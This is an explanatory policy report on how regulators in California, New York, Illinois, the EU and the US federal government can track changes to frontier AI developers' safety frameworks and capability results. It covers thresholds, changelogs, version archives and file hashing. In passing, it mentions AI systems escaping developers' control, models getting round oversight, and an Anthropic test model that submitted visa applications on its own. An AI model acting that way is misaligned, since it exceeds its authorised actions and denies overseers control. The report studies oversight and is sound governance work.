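# How public authorities can track changes in AI developers' safety frameworks and model capabilities

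## What authorities need to see, and why revisions are hard to read

A safety framework is a document in which an artificial intelligence (AI) developer states how it will assess catastrophic risks from its models and what it will do at each level of risk. These risks include help with biological weapons, large cyberattacks, and AI systems that escape their developers' control. Frontier developers, the companies that train the most capable general-purpose models, give these documents different names. Anthropic has a Responsible Scaling Policy, OpenAI a Preparedness Framework, and Google DeepMind a Frontier Safety Framework. The companies write the documents and revise them when they choose, but regulators in California and the European Union (EU) now use them to hold the companies to account. An official who wants to know whether protection has improved or weakened over the past year therefore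 has to track a standard that the regulated company can change.

### The if-then rule

Most frameworks rest on the rule that if a model reaches capability threshold X, the developer applies safeguard Y. Holden Karnofsky, who helped develop the idea, explained it for outsiders in the Carnegie Endowment's *If-Then Commitments for AI Risk Reduction* (2024). In his example, the threshold is a model whose advice would give a malicious novice a substantial chance, say more than one in ten, of producing and releasing a weapon of mass destruction. The novice has a college education, perhaps $50,000 and six months, and no deep relevant expertise.

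Once a model reaches that point, the developer may release it only in a form that reliably prevents even determined users from extracting such advice. The developer must also store the model's weights (the numbers that make up the trained model) where terrorists would be highly unlikely to obtain them. If it cannot do both, it must hold the model back. Below the threshold, the developer need do little beyond testing, so people who disagree about how soon dangerous models will arrive can still agree on the rule. The usual tests use tasks easier than the dangerous one, so they can show that a model is still well below the threshold but not exactly when it gets there. Karnofsky therefore suggested starting the safeguards early, when test results suggest that the threshold is near.

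A commitment is any statement in a framework that binds the developer to a practice, at any strength from "must" to "may". *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* (Stelling, Murray and colleagues, 2025) compares two versions of the framework of xAI, the developer of the Grok models. In February 2025 the company committed to notify law enforcement "immediately", but in August it wrote "we may notify". Both statements count as commitments, but the weaker wording matters because nobody could show that xAI had broken it.

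Thresholds for weapons usually depend on uplift, which is how much better a person does at a harmful task with a model's help than with other available tools alone. In principle, researchers can measure uplift by giving one group of novices the model, search engines and textbooks, giving a control group only the search engines and textbooks, and comparing their results. The measured uplift depends on what the control group may use, so a developer that gave that group last year's chatbot as well would probably report less uplift from the same model. *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies* (2025), by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, quotes policies in which OpenAI compares with the tools available in 2021 and Google DeepMind with a baseline without generative AI.

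A rule must also specify when it applies, and public release is sometimes too late. Even when a model is used only internally, meaning within the company that developed it, a thief can steal its weights, an employee can misuse it, and it can take actions nobody intended when working as an agent. *AI models can be dangerous before public deployment* therefore recommends testing a model for dangerous capabilities before widespread internal use.

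### From company policies to the Seoul pledges

Anthropic published the first framework on 19 September 2023. Perhaps its most notable feature, according to Anthropic's *Responsible Capability Scaling*, was a commitment to pause the scaling of the company's models, or delay their deployment, whenever its ability to build them outpaced its ability to follow its own safety procedures. A week later METR, then called ARC Evals, described what a good policy of this kind should contain. METR's *Responsible Scaling Policies (RSPs)* (2023) already said that developers should make sure they do not change their policies in a "rushed or opaque way". METR added that it did not intend such policies as a substitute for regulation.

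Governments took up the idea quickly. The UK government's *Emerging processes for frontier AI safety* advised companies to specify risk thresholds in advance, and on 21 May 2024, at the AI summit in Seoul, the British and South Korean governments announced that sixteen companies had promised to publish frameworks. The pledges, reproduced in AGORA's *Frontier AI Safety Commitments, AI Seoul Summit 2024* (2024), commit each company to set thresholds at which severe risks would be intolerable without adequate mitigation, explain how it would keep risks below them, and, in the extreme, not develop or deploy a model at all. The companies agreed that it should be possible to assess whether a model had breached a threshold, and promised to make that assessment themselves. They also expected their approaches to evolve and promised to be transparent about this, "including their reasons, through public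 updates". This commits a company to explain its changes but not to list them.

Four more companies joined later, and twelve of the twenty have published a framework: Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Magic, Naver, Meta, G42, Cohere, Microsoft, Amazon, xAI and NVIDIA. In early 2025, METR's *Frontier AI Safety Policies* listed Mistral AI and Zhipu AI among those that had not. Companies that published a framework have usually revised it since. Anthropic has issued nine versions in three years, five of them since February 2026, according to METR's *Published company policies*.

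### Missing rules, unexplained changes, incomparable figures

A developer's published framework may not show officials all of its rules. California's Senate Bill 53 (SB 53) lets developers redact passages to protect trade secrets, cybersecurity and national security, according to the Future of Privacy Forum's *California’s SB 53*. Developers can also place commitments in a companion document, a separate policy published alongside the framework. The Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index Summer 2026* (2026) found that the updated frameworks of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI sometimes lack quantitative thresholds and clear decision authority, so an official could read a whole framework without learning at what point the company would act or who would decide.

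An official who has the full current text of a framework may still not know what changed or why. Stelling and colleagues found that one version of Google DeepMind's framework set its threshold for AI that speeds up AI research at "substantially accelerating (e.g. 2x) from 2020–2024 rates". The next version changed this to "substantially accelerating from historical rates", which has no number or base period. *Silent Revision* (Zhu 2026), a study of how developers report their own revisions, points out that the company's announcement described its capability levels as "sharpened", which would lead readers to expect a more exact threshold. More broadly, on a strict count, readers of developers' own accounts could not identify about two-thirds of the material changes the study examined. A change is material if it alters a commitment's scope, trigger, responsible actor, strength, disclosure or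 consequence.

The capability results that developers report for new models are also hard to compare, because developers change the tests, the tools a model may use and the people they compare it with. A higher score can come from a more capable model, an easier test or more elicitation, which is the effort spent on getting a model to show its full ability through prompting, tools or further training. Even a single result can be hard to interpret. Transformer's *We need to know what's happening with AI* quotes an independent analyst who had studied OpenAI's biological-risk tests of its o1-preview model and could not tell whether the model met the company's own definition of "high risk". The analyst doubted that OpenAI could tell either. If nobody can tell whether one result meets a threshold, a series of results from different tests will not show whether models are getting closer to it.

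### A raised threshold and a rising score

A hypothetical case shows what happens when an authority closes only one of these gaps. A developer tests how well novices carry out a difficult laboratory procedure with its model's help, on a scale from 0 to 100. Its framework requires strict safeguards before it releases any model that scores 40 or more. Its spring model scores 35. In the autumn, the developer publishes a new version of the framework that raises the threshold to 60 and, in the same quarter, tests a new model that scores 52.

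| | Spring | Autumn |
|---|---|---|
| Threshold in force | 40 | 60 |
| Model's score | 35 | 52 |
| Result under the threshold in force | Passes by 5 points | Passes by 8 points |
| Result under the spring threshold | Passes by 5 points | Exceeds it by 12 points |

An official who has the current framework and the autumn test report will conclude that the model passed, which is correct based on those two documents. If the authority then obtains a capability series, meaning repeated and comparable measurements of the same ability, the official will learn that scores rose by 17 points. The rise will still look reassuring if the official compares the scores only with the current threshold, because the autumn model seems to pass by a wider margin than the five points required in spring.

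A colleague who has a redline (a marked-up copy showing every textual difference between the two versions) but no scores has the opposite problem. This official can see that the threshold rose by 20 points, but not whether the change affected any release. If the best model still scored 35, it would have affected none. An official needs both the old threshold and the new score to see that the autumn model would have triggered the safeguards in spring, and that it avoided them because the developer had raised the threshold.

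Even those two records can mislead an official who can't see all of the rules. Suppose the spring framework covered both internal use and release, but a redacted paragraph in the autumn version limits the rule to release. The company may have been using the new model internally for months, and the official comparing 52 with 60 would be checking a rule that no longer covers that use.

### Correction or dilution

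None of this shows that the developer did anything wrong. Whether it did depends largely on how novices scored without the model, which the table omits. If a control group with search engines and textbooks scored 38, the old threshold of 40 meant an uplift of only two points. The developer would have been restricting models hardly more useful than a library, and raising the threshold would be a correction. If the control group scored only 10, the old threshold already meant an uplift of 30 points, and the revision let the developer release a model that gives novices 42 points of help without the promised safeguards. The redline and the scores in the table would be the same in both cases.

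Timing helps tell them apart. A developer that ran the control group before testing the autumn model has a more believable explanation than one that looked for a reason after seeing the score, though evidence gathered late can still be sound.

Developers wrote the first frameworks for models that did not yet exist, so they were bound to get some things wrong. Karnofsky warned in 2024 that many of the tests and safeguards then in favour "could look ill-conceived after just another year or two" of learning. An authority that treated every loosened commitment as bad faith would push companies to keep rules that the evidence no longer supports. Stelling and colleagues caution that weaker wording does not prove weaker protection, because a company may strengthen its internal practice while it simplifies the public text, or do the reverse. They also found that without changelogs and stated reasons,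 an outsider cannot easily distinguish adaptation from weakening. The burden of showing which it was therefore falls on the developer, who has the test results.

In its February 2026 revision, version 3.0, Anthropic removed its unilateral pause commitments, the part of the policy it had singled out in 2023, and published extensive reasoning for the decision. Stelling and colleagues cite this as a sign that more transparent revision is feasible. Although the Future of Life Institute recommended that Anthropic reverse changes made in that version, its recommendation concerned the changes themselves rather than how openly Anthropic made them. The explanation gave critics specific reasoning to dispute, but it was less useful for finding the smaller changes because, as Zhu found, Anthropic named classes of change without listing each one.

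### Which authorities are involved

The two most important offices in California are the Office of Emergency Services, which receives developers' reports of critical safety incidents, and the Attorney General, who can sue developers that violate SB 53. Companies that have signed the EU's code of practice send their frameworks and each update to the AI Office, the European Commission body that oversees general-purpose models. New York and Illinois have also enacted laws on frontier AI, which AEI's *Regulating the Frontier* (2026) compares with California's.

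National testing institutes, by contrast, run their own evaluations of models. Britain has the AI Security Institute, and the United States has the Center for AI Standards and Innovation, which was called the US AI Safety Institute until 2025. Because testing and enforcement are separate, a testing institute may have good capability figures but no say over a developer's framework, while an attorney general who has the power to sue may never see those figures.

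There is a case for giving these bodies better evidence even if developers act in good faith. *Trust but Verify*, a Carnegie Endowment report on implementing California's SB 53 (Singer, Ziosi et al., 2026), describes an evidence dilemma in which policymakers who respond too early may entrench ineffective rules, while those who wait may leave society exposed to serious risks. The law addresses this dilemma by letting companies design their own practices, requiring them to disclose the evidence behind those practices, and giving government bodies the means to verify the companies' claims.

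In November 2026, California officials recommended that the state, instead of companies, set baseline standards, according to the Governor of California's *Governor Newsom’s nation-leading AI safety framework is getting even stronger* (2026). The developer in the invented case could then not lower its safeguards below the state's minimum by moving its own threshold from 40 to 60. The state would still need comparable scores and control-group results to decide where to set the minimum. These are only recommendations so far, so officials still have to work with the texts that developers write.

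## Establish what current law already requires

As of December 2026, an official who wants to see a developer's framework can rely on two regimes, California's SB 53 and the EU's AI Act. SB 53 has applied since 1 January 2026, and companies use the EU's code of practice to show that they comply with the AI Act. New York's law takes effect on 1 January 2027, and Illinois will not require frameworks until 2028. The US federal government has so far demanded reports of incidents but not of safety rules.

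The three state laws use the same definitions. A frontier model is a general-purpose model whose training, including any later fine-tuning, took more than 10²⁶ computing operations. A company that has trained one, or has started to, is a frontier developer. It is a "large" frontier developer if it and its affiliates had more than $500 million in revenue in the previous calendar year. Only large developers must have a framework. A company with a frontier model and $300 million in revenue only has to publish basic facts about each new model and report serious incidents. If it had a voluntary framework, it could weaken that framework without having to notify anyone.

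### California

SB 53, reproduced in AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), requires a large developer to write, publish and comply with a framework covering catastrophic risk. The statute defines this as a foreseeable risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in damage, in a single incident. The framework must describe how the company approaches ten subjects:

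1. using national standards, international standards and industry best practice
2. setting thresholds for dangerous capabilities and assessing models against them
3. applying safeguards based on those assessments
4. reviewing assessments and safeguards before deploying a model or using it extensively within the company
5. using third parties to assess risks and safeguards
6. revisiting and updating the framework, including any criteria that trigger an update
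7. protecting unreleased model weights
8. identifying and responding to critical safety incidents
9. governing itself so that it carries out these processes
10. managing risks from internal use, including from models that get round oversight

An official would want to compare most of these subjects between versions, but the statute lets the company decide what to say about each one. A threshold need not be a number, so a developer could replace "40 points on the laboratory test" with "a meaningful level of assistance" and still have described its approach to thresholds.

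The developer must review its framework at least once a year and update it "as appropriate". If it makes a "material modification", it must publish the modified framework and "a justification for that modification" within 30 days. The statute does not define "material modification", so the developer is the first to decide whether a change counts as one.

The statute's wording also leaves unclear how much a justification must cover. On one reading, a company can't justify a change without identifying it, so a company that revises twelve commitments must give twelve reasons. On another, the whole revision is one modification that needs one justification, so a paragraph about it is enough. A drafter who wants the stricter reading should explicitly require a reason for each change.

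The 30 days run from the modification, so a change can take effect before anyone outside the company can read it. Suppose the developer in the earlier example raised its threshold from 40 to 60 on 1 October and released its autumn model, which scored 52, on the same day. Its report on the model would be due at once, but the developer would have until 31 October to publish the new framework. Until then, the report could list the model as below the threshold for strict safeguards while the published framework still put that threshold at 40. SB 53 has no rule on which version governs a release in that period. Its ban on materially misleading statements about compliance might cover the report, but the ban exempts statements made reasonably and in good faith.

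The statute's main source of capability information is the report that every frontier developer must publish when it deploys a new or substantially modified model. The report must give basic facts such as the release date and intended uses. A large developer must also summarize its catastrophic-risk assessments, their results, the involvement of outside evaluators and any other steps it took under its framework. It does not have to name the tests, give the scores or repeat the tests it ran on its previous model. A developer could therefore conclude in two successive reports that a risk is low without giving a figure to compare.

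A large developer must send the Office of Emergency Services a confidential summary of "any assessment" of catastrophic risk from internal use of its models every three months. It can choose another reasonable schedule by notifying the office in writing, without the office's consent. Because the duty applies to assessments the developer has made, a developer that makes none in a quarter may have nothing to send.

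These summaries and incident reports are the only documents that developers must send to the state. Developers must publish their frameworks on their websites, but they need not notify any agency when they change them.

### New York

*New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026), an alert from the law firm Wiley, reports that the governor signed the final version of the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act on 27 March 2026. The amendment repealed and replaced the operative text of the 2025 act, so older commentary may describe duties that no longer exist. It also set the start date of 1 January 2027, which the codified text in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1424* still showed on 10 November.

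The replacement text, in the New York State Senate's *Senate Bill 8828* (2026), applies to models that companies develop, deploy or operate at least partly in the state. It repeats California's ten subjects, yearly review, deployment reports and 30-day justification, and also leaves "material modification" undefined. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes the two laws' framework and report requirements as identical. The one difference in wording is that a New York framework must describe "in detail" how the developer "handles" each subject. The attorney general might use those words against a framework with vague thresholds, though it is unclear how much more they require than California's.

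New York differs more in how it will administer the law. It creates an office within the Department of Financial Services, funded by the large developers, to run the scheme. Developers need the office's agreement to submit their summaries on internal use less often than every three months, and the office may share these summaries with other government bodies. Developers must report a critical safety incident within 72 hours, compared with 15 days in California. They must also file a disclosure statement every two years, but the contents listed in the act are mainly the company's identity, owners and contacts.

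Section 1429, which lets the office make rules, may be the most useful provision for tracking frameworks. The office may consider additional reporting or publication requirements, including "the transmission of frontier AI frameworks to the office", if it finds that they would help safety and transparency. New York's regulators could probably use this power to require advance notice of revisions, or a list of changes, without new legislation. SB 53 gives California's Office of Emergency Services no comparable power, authorising it to make regulations only about federal standards for incident reporting.

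### Illinois

Illinois's governor signed the state's Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act on 6 July 2026. The act goes beyond California's and New York's laws by requiring an independent audit every year, as Levi, Ridgway and colleagues (2026) explain in *Illinois Enacts AI Safety Law*. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) otherwise places the three laws in the same regulatory template.

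Under the Illinois General Assembly's *Artificial Intelligence Safety Measures Act*, large developers must file a disclosure statement from 1 January 2027, but the framework and audit duties begin on 1 January 2028. The subsections on deployment reports and internal-use summaries give no start date, so a compliance calendar should allow for the possibility that they apply before 2028.

The framework must cover the same ten subjects, and the developer has the same 30 days to publish a material modification and its justification. The agency in charge is the Illinois Emergency Management Agency and Office of Homeland Security. The developer must report on internal use every three months unless the agency agrees otherwise.

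At deployment, developers must provide their risk summaries in a machine-readable format "to facilitate verification of model claims". This would help an analyst collect results from many reports automatically, but it would not make the results comparable, since one company's file might contain a test score and another's only the word "low".

The auditor must have access to unredacted versions of the published documents and must report whether the developer has substantially complied with the act's section on framework duties. That section includes the rule on material modifications, so an auditor should notice if a company has changed its framework without publishing a justification. The developer must publish a summary of the findings and a redacted copy of the report within 30 days of receiving it.

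However, the audit tests only compliance, so a company can weaken its framework and still pass. If the developer in the example published its new threshold of 60 with a reason, followed it and met its other duties, the auditor could properly give it a clean report.

### The EU code of practice

In the EU, the AI Act sets the relevant binding duties for general-purpose models "with systemic risk", and the code of practice gives companies one way to show that they meet them. The act presumes systemic risk for any model trained with more than 10²⁵ operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold, and has no revenue test. According to artificialintelligenceact.eu's *Overview of the Code of Practice* (2025), the rules took effect on 2 August 2025 and the Commission's enforcement powers a year later. Models released before August 2025 have until 2 August 2027 to comply.

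The European Commission's list of signatories in August 2025 included Amazon, Anthropic, Google, Microsoft, Mistral AI and OpenAI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, the one that deals with frameworks, and Meta announced that it would not sign. Companies can join later, so an official should check the current list.

The act requires even a company that has not signed the code to evaluate its models, assess and mitigate systemic risks, report serious incidents and keep its models secure. The company must show by other adequate means that it complies. It does not have to give the AI Office the documents the code specifies, such as a changelog, or meet the code's deadlines. The Commission can request information from it, but officials would have to know what to ask for.

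The safety and security chapter by Samwald, Bengio and colleagues in *Code of Practice for General-Purpose AI Models* covers revisions in more detail than any of the state laws. Under Measure 1.3, every update to a framework must come with a version number, the date of the change and a changelog "describing how and why the Framework has been updated". A company cannot avoid this requirement by deciding that a change is immaterial. Signatories must also assess the framework at least every 12 months once the model is on the market, and sooner if they have reason to think the framework has become inadequate. The assessment must include any failures to follow the framework since the previous assessment and the reasons for those failures.

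Measure 1.4 gives the AI Office unredacted access to the framework and each update within five business days of the company's final approval. In the October example, the AI Office would have the new threshold, with an explanation, about three weeks before the Californian deadline. The changelog might still be vague. A company could write that it had "refined its biological thresholds in light of new evidence", which describes in general terms how and why the framework changed but omits the move from 40 to 60. The AI Office could find those figures by comparing the two versions of the framework, if both include them.

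Some of the code's rules on content should make that comparison easier. For the main categories of systemic risk, companies must define measurable risk tiers in terms of model capabilities, including at least one tier that the model has not reached. A threshold such as Google DeepMind's "substantially accelerating from historical rates" is hard to reconcile with the requirement that tiers be measurable, unless the company gives the AI Office a measure that the public version lacks.

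Measure 1.1 also requires signatories to estimate, for each risk with tiers, when they will have a model that exceeds the highest tier any of their models has reached. They can give a range of dates or a probability distribution, and must state their assumptions. Because signatories have to keep the framework up to date, the AI Office should receive a series of these estimates over time. If the expected date for the next tier kept getting later while test scores rose, officials would have good reason to ask whether the signatory had redefined the tier.

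The capability evidence itself comes in the model reports required by Commitment 7. Before a signatory places a model on the market, it must send the AI Office a report that includes:

- all evaluation results relevant to understanding the model's systemic risks
- how it ran and scored the tests, and how it elicited the model's abilities
- how the scores compare with human baselines, where applicable, and across versions of the model
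- at least five random samples of inputs and outputs from each relevant evaluation
- how the model's capabilities differ from those of the company's other models on the market
- how its future models may differ, and the techniques it plans to use over the next six months

The company must update the report if something materially undermines its case that the risks are acceptable. The code's examples include a serious incident, a change in the model's abilities and new, much better test methods. For its most capable models, the company must also send an update at least every six months. It can skip this regular update if the model has not changed, if it will release a more capable model within a month, or if the model meets the code's criteria for being similarly safe to, or safer than, an accepted reference model. Each update needs its own changelog.

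From these reports, an AI Office official could learn that the example's score had risen from 35 to 52 and check whether the company had also changed the tools or the amount of elicitation. A Californian official would receive far less information. But Samwald and colleagues require reports only for models placed on the market, so a model that a company uses only internally does not need one. The framework must still cover such models, and the AI Office can learn something about them from the section on future plans. California's quarterly summaries cover internal use more directly, despite their limits.

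The EU public may see much less than officials in Brussels, who receive the changelogs and detailed results. Signatories must publish a summary of their framework and model reports only "if and insofar as necessary" to assess or mitigate systemic risks. Outside researchers will often learn more from the full frameworks that California requires companies to post.

### The federal government

No US federal statute requires a safety framework. On 2 June 2026, the president signed an order on AI and security (*Executive Order 14409*, Federal Register, 2026). It directs agencies to develop a classified process for assessing models' cyber capabilities, according to the Center for Cybersecurity Policy and Law's *Trump EO Starts the Next Phase of AI Cybersecurity Policy*. Developers may voluntarily give the government access to the models it designates for up to 30 days before releasing them to other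 trusted partners. *OpenAI Agents' Covert Cooperation Before Cyberattacks* (Hiscott, Blair and Hendrycks, 2026) reports that the White House announced a framework for evaluating frontier capabilities in August but did not publish it.

A second order followed on 29 September, together with an industry accord. *White House unveils 'super intelligence' executive order and industry accord* (Robles, 2026) reports that the vice president used the occasion to praise working with AI companies instead of regulating them. Six companies signed the accord. *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord* (Mascellino, 2026) describes it as a voluntary agreement on internal controls, audits and board oversight.

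The duty to report incidents came ten days later, after Anthropic told the State Department that one of its test models had submitted 20 visa applications through a public website. In a statement to Axios, the White House's AI task force, the Super Intelligence Force, said all AI companies have a national security obligation to notify the government of incidents and fix the problem (Aydogan, 2026, *Trump administration mandates AI incident reporting after Anthropic disclosure*). The statement did not specify penalties or a means of enforcement.

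The duty's public basis is therefore a news report of a statement, which gives a drafter little to cite. The reporting system was also unfinished. *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock* (Stan, 2026) reported on 16 October that a defence official would build it, and that the task force had not discussed new laws or rules at its first meeting, on 15 October. At that meeting, the task force adopted a charter that gives it until mid-February 2027 to settle how the government should handle the technology. *White House's AI task force gets to work* (Gold, 2026) says the task force also commissioned a report from the president's science advisers that will cover "model control and accountability".

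*The strongest AI bills yet* (Hashim, Irwin and Ford, 2026) reports that the government's task force has since also given frontier developers until 31 December to hire external safety auditors. It adds that a proposed licensing bill would in effect formalise the administration's current approach, which suggests that federal review before release may be less voluntary in practice than on paper. Neither step gives the public access to developers' safety frameworks or capability results.

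A fuller federal mechanism could reduce what the states receive. All three state laws let developers meet the incident-reporting duty through an equivalent federal standard, once the state has designated one. New York would still require copies of the federal reports. California can accept a standard that doesn't require reports to the state, so its officials could lose a source of information. Illinois's clause refers to compliance with the whole act, but the federal standard would have to include equivalent audits. The October statement, as reported, appears to contain too little to qualify in any of the three states.

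### The regimes side by side

| | California | New York | Illinois | EU code | US federal |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Start | 1 January 2026 | 1 January 2027 | Disclosure statement 2027; framework and audit 2028 | AI Act duties August 2025; enforcement August 2026 | Incident duty announced October 2026 |
| Who must have a framework | Developers with a model above 10²⁶ operations and revenue above $500 million | Same, for models with a link to the state | Same as California | Signatories whose models pose systemic risk | Nobody |
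| Who receives the framework | Public | Public | Public; auditor sees unredacted text | AI Office, unredacted, within five business days; public summary only if necessary | Nobody |
| Duty after a revision | New text and a justification within 30 days, if material | Same | Same | Changelog, version number and date for any update | None |
| Capability information | Summary of results at deployment | Same | Same, machine-readable | Full relevant results before release; updates at least every six months for leading models, with exceptions | Voluntary access before release |
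| Internal use | Summary every three months, or on a schedule the developer sets | Same, but the office must agree to another schedule | Same, but the agency must agree to another schedule | Framework applies; no separate model report | Incidents |
| Regular public report by officials | Incidents and whistleblowing, from 2027 | Incidents and other relevant information, from 2028 | Incidents and other relevant information, from 2029 | None in the code | None announced; one report commissioned |

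### What no regime requires yet

None of these regimes requires a developer to list every material change with the old wording, the new wording and the direction of the change. The state laws require a justification, and the EU's changelog must cover how and why the framework changed. A company could plausibly claim to have complied with either rule by describing its revision in two general paragraphs. New York's office could use its rule-making power to require a full list. The regulators in New York and Illinois might also be able to require one through disclosure statements, which must contain "all the information required" by the regulator. This route is weaker because a developer could object that the items the statutes go on to list are unrelated to frameworks.

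There is no common measure of capability either. California's legislature found that "mandatory, standardized, and objective reporting" was necessary, yet SB 53 only requires each company to summarise the assessments it chose to make under its own framework. Illinois standardises the file format at most. The EU code requires state-of-the-art evaluations and detailed information about them, but signatories can use different tests for the same risk and change their tests between models. The classified federal process might produce a common measure of cyber capabilities, but the government has not published it, so neither state officials nor the public could use it to follow a trend.

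Finally, no public body has a duty to report whether developers' frameworks are getting stronger or weaker. California requires three agencies to report yearly, starting by 1 January 2027, but on other subjects. The Office of Emergency Services will cover incidents, the Attorney General will cover whistleblowers' reports, and the Department of Technology will advise on whether the law's definitions still fit the companies at the frontier. The EU's AI Act provides for monitoring whether codes of practice achieve their objectives, but this need not include tracking each company's revisions to its framework.

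New York comes closest to requiring an authority to report changes in developers' safety frameworks. Its office must publish a yearly report that includes any information it considers relevant to the safety of frontier models, and Illinois has a similar provision. Either state could use its report to show which commitments had changed and whether they had become stronger or weaker, but neither has to. New York's first report is due in January 2028, when large developers will have been revising their frameworks under the act for a full year.

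## Collect every version of a developer's safety rules

Developers do not always keep old versions of their safety rules online. Anthropic issued four versions of its Frontier Compliance Framework, the document it uses to comply with SB 53, between December 2025 and July 2026. When Zhu collected developers' documents, the first three were no longer on the portal that hosts the framework. The July version includes Anthropic's changelog for all four, but readers can't check it against the earlier texts. An authority should therefore build its own dated archive before it needs to investigate a particular revision.

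### What belongs in the archive

Developers usually spread their rules across more than one document. When Anthropic published the compliance framework, it said its older Responsible Scaling Policy would remain voluntary and could go beyond the law or differ from it. OpenAI made a similar division in May 2026. Its Preparedness Framework still sets out its own approach to the most serious risks, while a new Frontier Governance Framework, according to OpenAI (2026), applies parts of that approach to specific legal obligations. An archive of these two companies' rules would need at least the following.

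| Document | Purpose | Known versions | Problem for an archive |
|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic: Responsible Scaling Policy | Voluntary policy | Nine, September 2023 to July 2026 | Two files replaced under an unchanged label |
| Anthropic: Frontier Compliance Framework | Compliance with SB 53 and other laws | Four, December 2025 to July 2026 | First three missing from the portal |
| Anthropic: Frontier Safety Roadmap | Dated safety goals | Edited in place since February 2026 | No version numbers; public text redacted |
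| Anthropic: noncompliance policy | How staff report breaches of the Responsible Scaling Policy | December 2025 and March 2026 | Update in use internally before publication |
| OpenAI: Preparedness Framework | Company's own approach to severe risks | December 2023 and April 2025 | Rewrite under way |
| OpenAI: Frontier Governance Framework | Framework for California; public summary for the EU | May 2026 | Full EU version not public |
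| OpenAI: AI Safety Incident Response Plan | How staff classify and handle incidents | None published | Only an outline is public |

The table includes two internal procedures. A procedure belongs in the archive if an official needs it to work out what the company will do under its framework. For example, under OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, the incident response plan determines whether an event counts as a safety incident and how severe it is. Without the plan, an official knows that OpenAI has a process for incidents but not which events would trigger it.

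Anthropic has published its procedure for reporting breaches. According to the version history (Anthropic, 2026), the company released an update to staff in February 2026 and published it on 24 March. For at least three weeks, outsiders were reading a procedure that staff no longer used. An archive that records only publication dates would put the change in the wrong month.

Some rules first appear in blog posts. *OpenAI is rewriting its safety rules after the Hugging Face breach* (Constantin, 2026) reported on 18 August that OpenAI had made a new form of monitoring mandatory for its most capable training runs. The monitoring had applied since 7 August whenever Astra, then an upcoming model, used tools. Both of OpenAI's frameworks predate this rule. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, posted on 28 September, set out further guidelines and said that a framework "to codify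 these practices" was still in preparation. In November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* described safeguards from research to release. As of early December, no replacement for the Preparedness Framework appears to be public, so an archive without these posts would miss several months of rules.

For every item, the archive should record:

- the developer, the title and the version label
- the dates on which the company adopted the text, put it into effect and published it
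- the web address, and the date and time of capture
- the original file, a plain-text copy and a hash, which is a short fingerprint of the file
- any other documents on which the text relies

### When a commitment moves to another document

A commitment that disappears from a framework may still exist in another document. Until February 2026, Anthropic's Responsible Scaling Policy described the security audits the company expected to carry out for its more dangerous models, including independent validation of its threat modelling, sample-based checks on whether security controls worked, and periodic tests by renowned outside experts. Version 3.0 dropped this passage. Zhu first classified the commitment as removed, then as relocated, because Anthropic's compliance framework states that its security controls are "regularly tested and independently reviewed". The new wording is much less specific,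 and Anthropic's account of the revision did not connect the two passages.

The missing versions make it hard to date this move. Zhu compared the February policy with the July compliance framework, the only version of the framework available. If the July sentence was already there in December, Anthropic kept some form of the commitment throughout, but if the company added it later, there was a gap in the commitment. The changelog lists no change to the security section, which suggests the sentence was there from the start, but an official would need the first version to confirm this.

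Across the revisions in the study, Zhu found eight commitments that remained only in a companion document or a section of non-binding recommendations. On the strict count, the developers did not identify six of these changes in their accounts.

Moving a commitment between documents can also affect whether the state can enforce it, because SB 53's duties on revision apply only to the framework. If only the compliance framework counts, Anthropic could weaken a commitment found solely in its Responsible Scaling Policy without giving California a reason. Moving a commitment from that voluntary policy into the compliance framework might give it legal force for the first time.

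The documents may not be legally separate, however. OpenAI designates the Frontier Governance Framework as its framework under SB 53, but adds that this and the Preparedness Framework "together describe OpenAI's practices". It also refers readers to an appendix of the Preparedness Framework for details of how it governs deployment. An attorney general could argue that the appendix is therefore part of the California framework. If it isn't, OpenAI could change those details in its current rewrite without changing the document it offers for compliance. A drafter can avoid this dispute by defining a framework to include every document it relies on, and by treating the movement of text between documents as a change to both.

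Two documents that cover the same risk can also be updated at different times. Anthropic revised its threshold for novel chemical and biological weapons in the Responsible Scaling Policy on 26 May 2026, but did not revise the corresponding threshold in its compliance framework until 8 June. For 13 days, the voluntary and legal documents apparently set different thresholds. An official reviewing a model released on 1 June would need the compliance framework dated 2 March, which is one of the versions missing from the portal.

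OpenAI's treatment of manipulation shows how one document can give a misleading history of a subject. Goldman and Kahn (2025), in *OpenAI updated its safety framework*, reported that the company no longer treated mass manipulation and disinformation as a critical risk. The new version, OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025), tracked three areas of capability, none of which was manipulation. Thirteen months later, the Frontier Governance Framework listed harmful manipulation as one of four risk categories. An official with only the Preparedness Framework would conclude that OpenAI had abandoned the subject, and one with only the newer document might think the company had just taken it up.

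The restored commitment was limited. OpenAI gives three capability tiers for each of the other categories but none for manipulation, and calls its approach "exploratory". It also suggests that monitoring after release may suit these risks better than testing models beforehand. That may be reasonable, since influence campaigns depend heavily on how people use a model, but it gives officials no capability threshold to track.

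### Files replaced under the same label

Even a complete list of version numbers can miss changes. Zhu found nine cases in which a developer replaced a file with an altered one but kept the same address or version label. Most of the edits were trivial. Google DeepMind corrected the spelling of a contributor's surname, Anthropic added a link, and Microsoft repaired broken text. By Zhu's definition, only one of the nine replacements contained material changes.

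That was version 1.1 of Meta's Frontier AI Framework, dated 3 February 2025. In a replacement file from March, Meta deleted the words "match or" from the statement of scope, so the framework still covered models that exceed frontier capabilities but no longer covered those that only match them. In the condition for withholding a model, Meta also replaced "a catastrophic outcome" with "a threat scenario". It published no account of these edits. Two officials who had downloaded version 1.1 a few weeks apart could have disagreed about whether it covered a particular model while both quoting their copies correctly.

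A cryptographic hash reveals a swap like this without anyone rereading the document. SHA-256, the method Zhu used, converts a file's contents into a string of 64 characters. The same file always gives the same string, and it is practically impossible to change even one letter of the file without changing the string. The hash of Meta's original file begins with 9fa301d and that of the replacement with 8f88ef3. An official who had recorded the first hash in February could have downloaded "version 1.1" again in April, computed its hash and seen that the file had changed.

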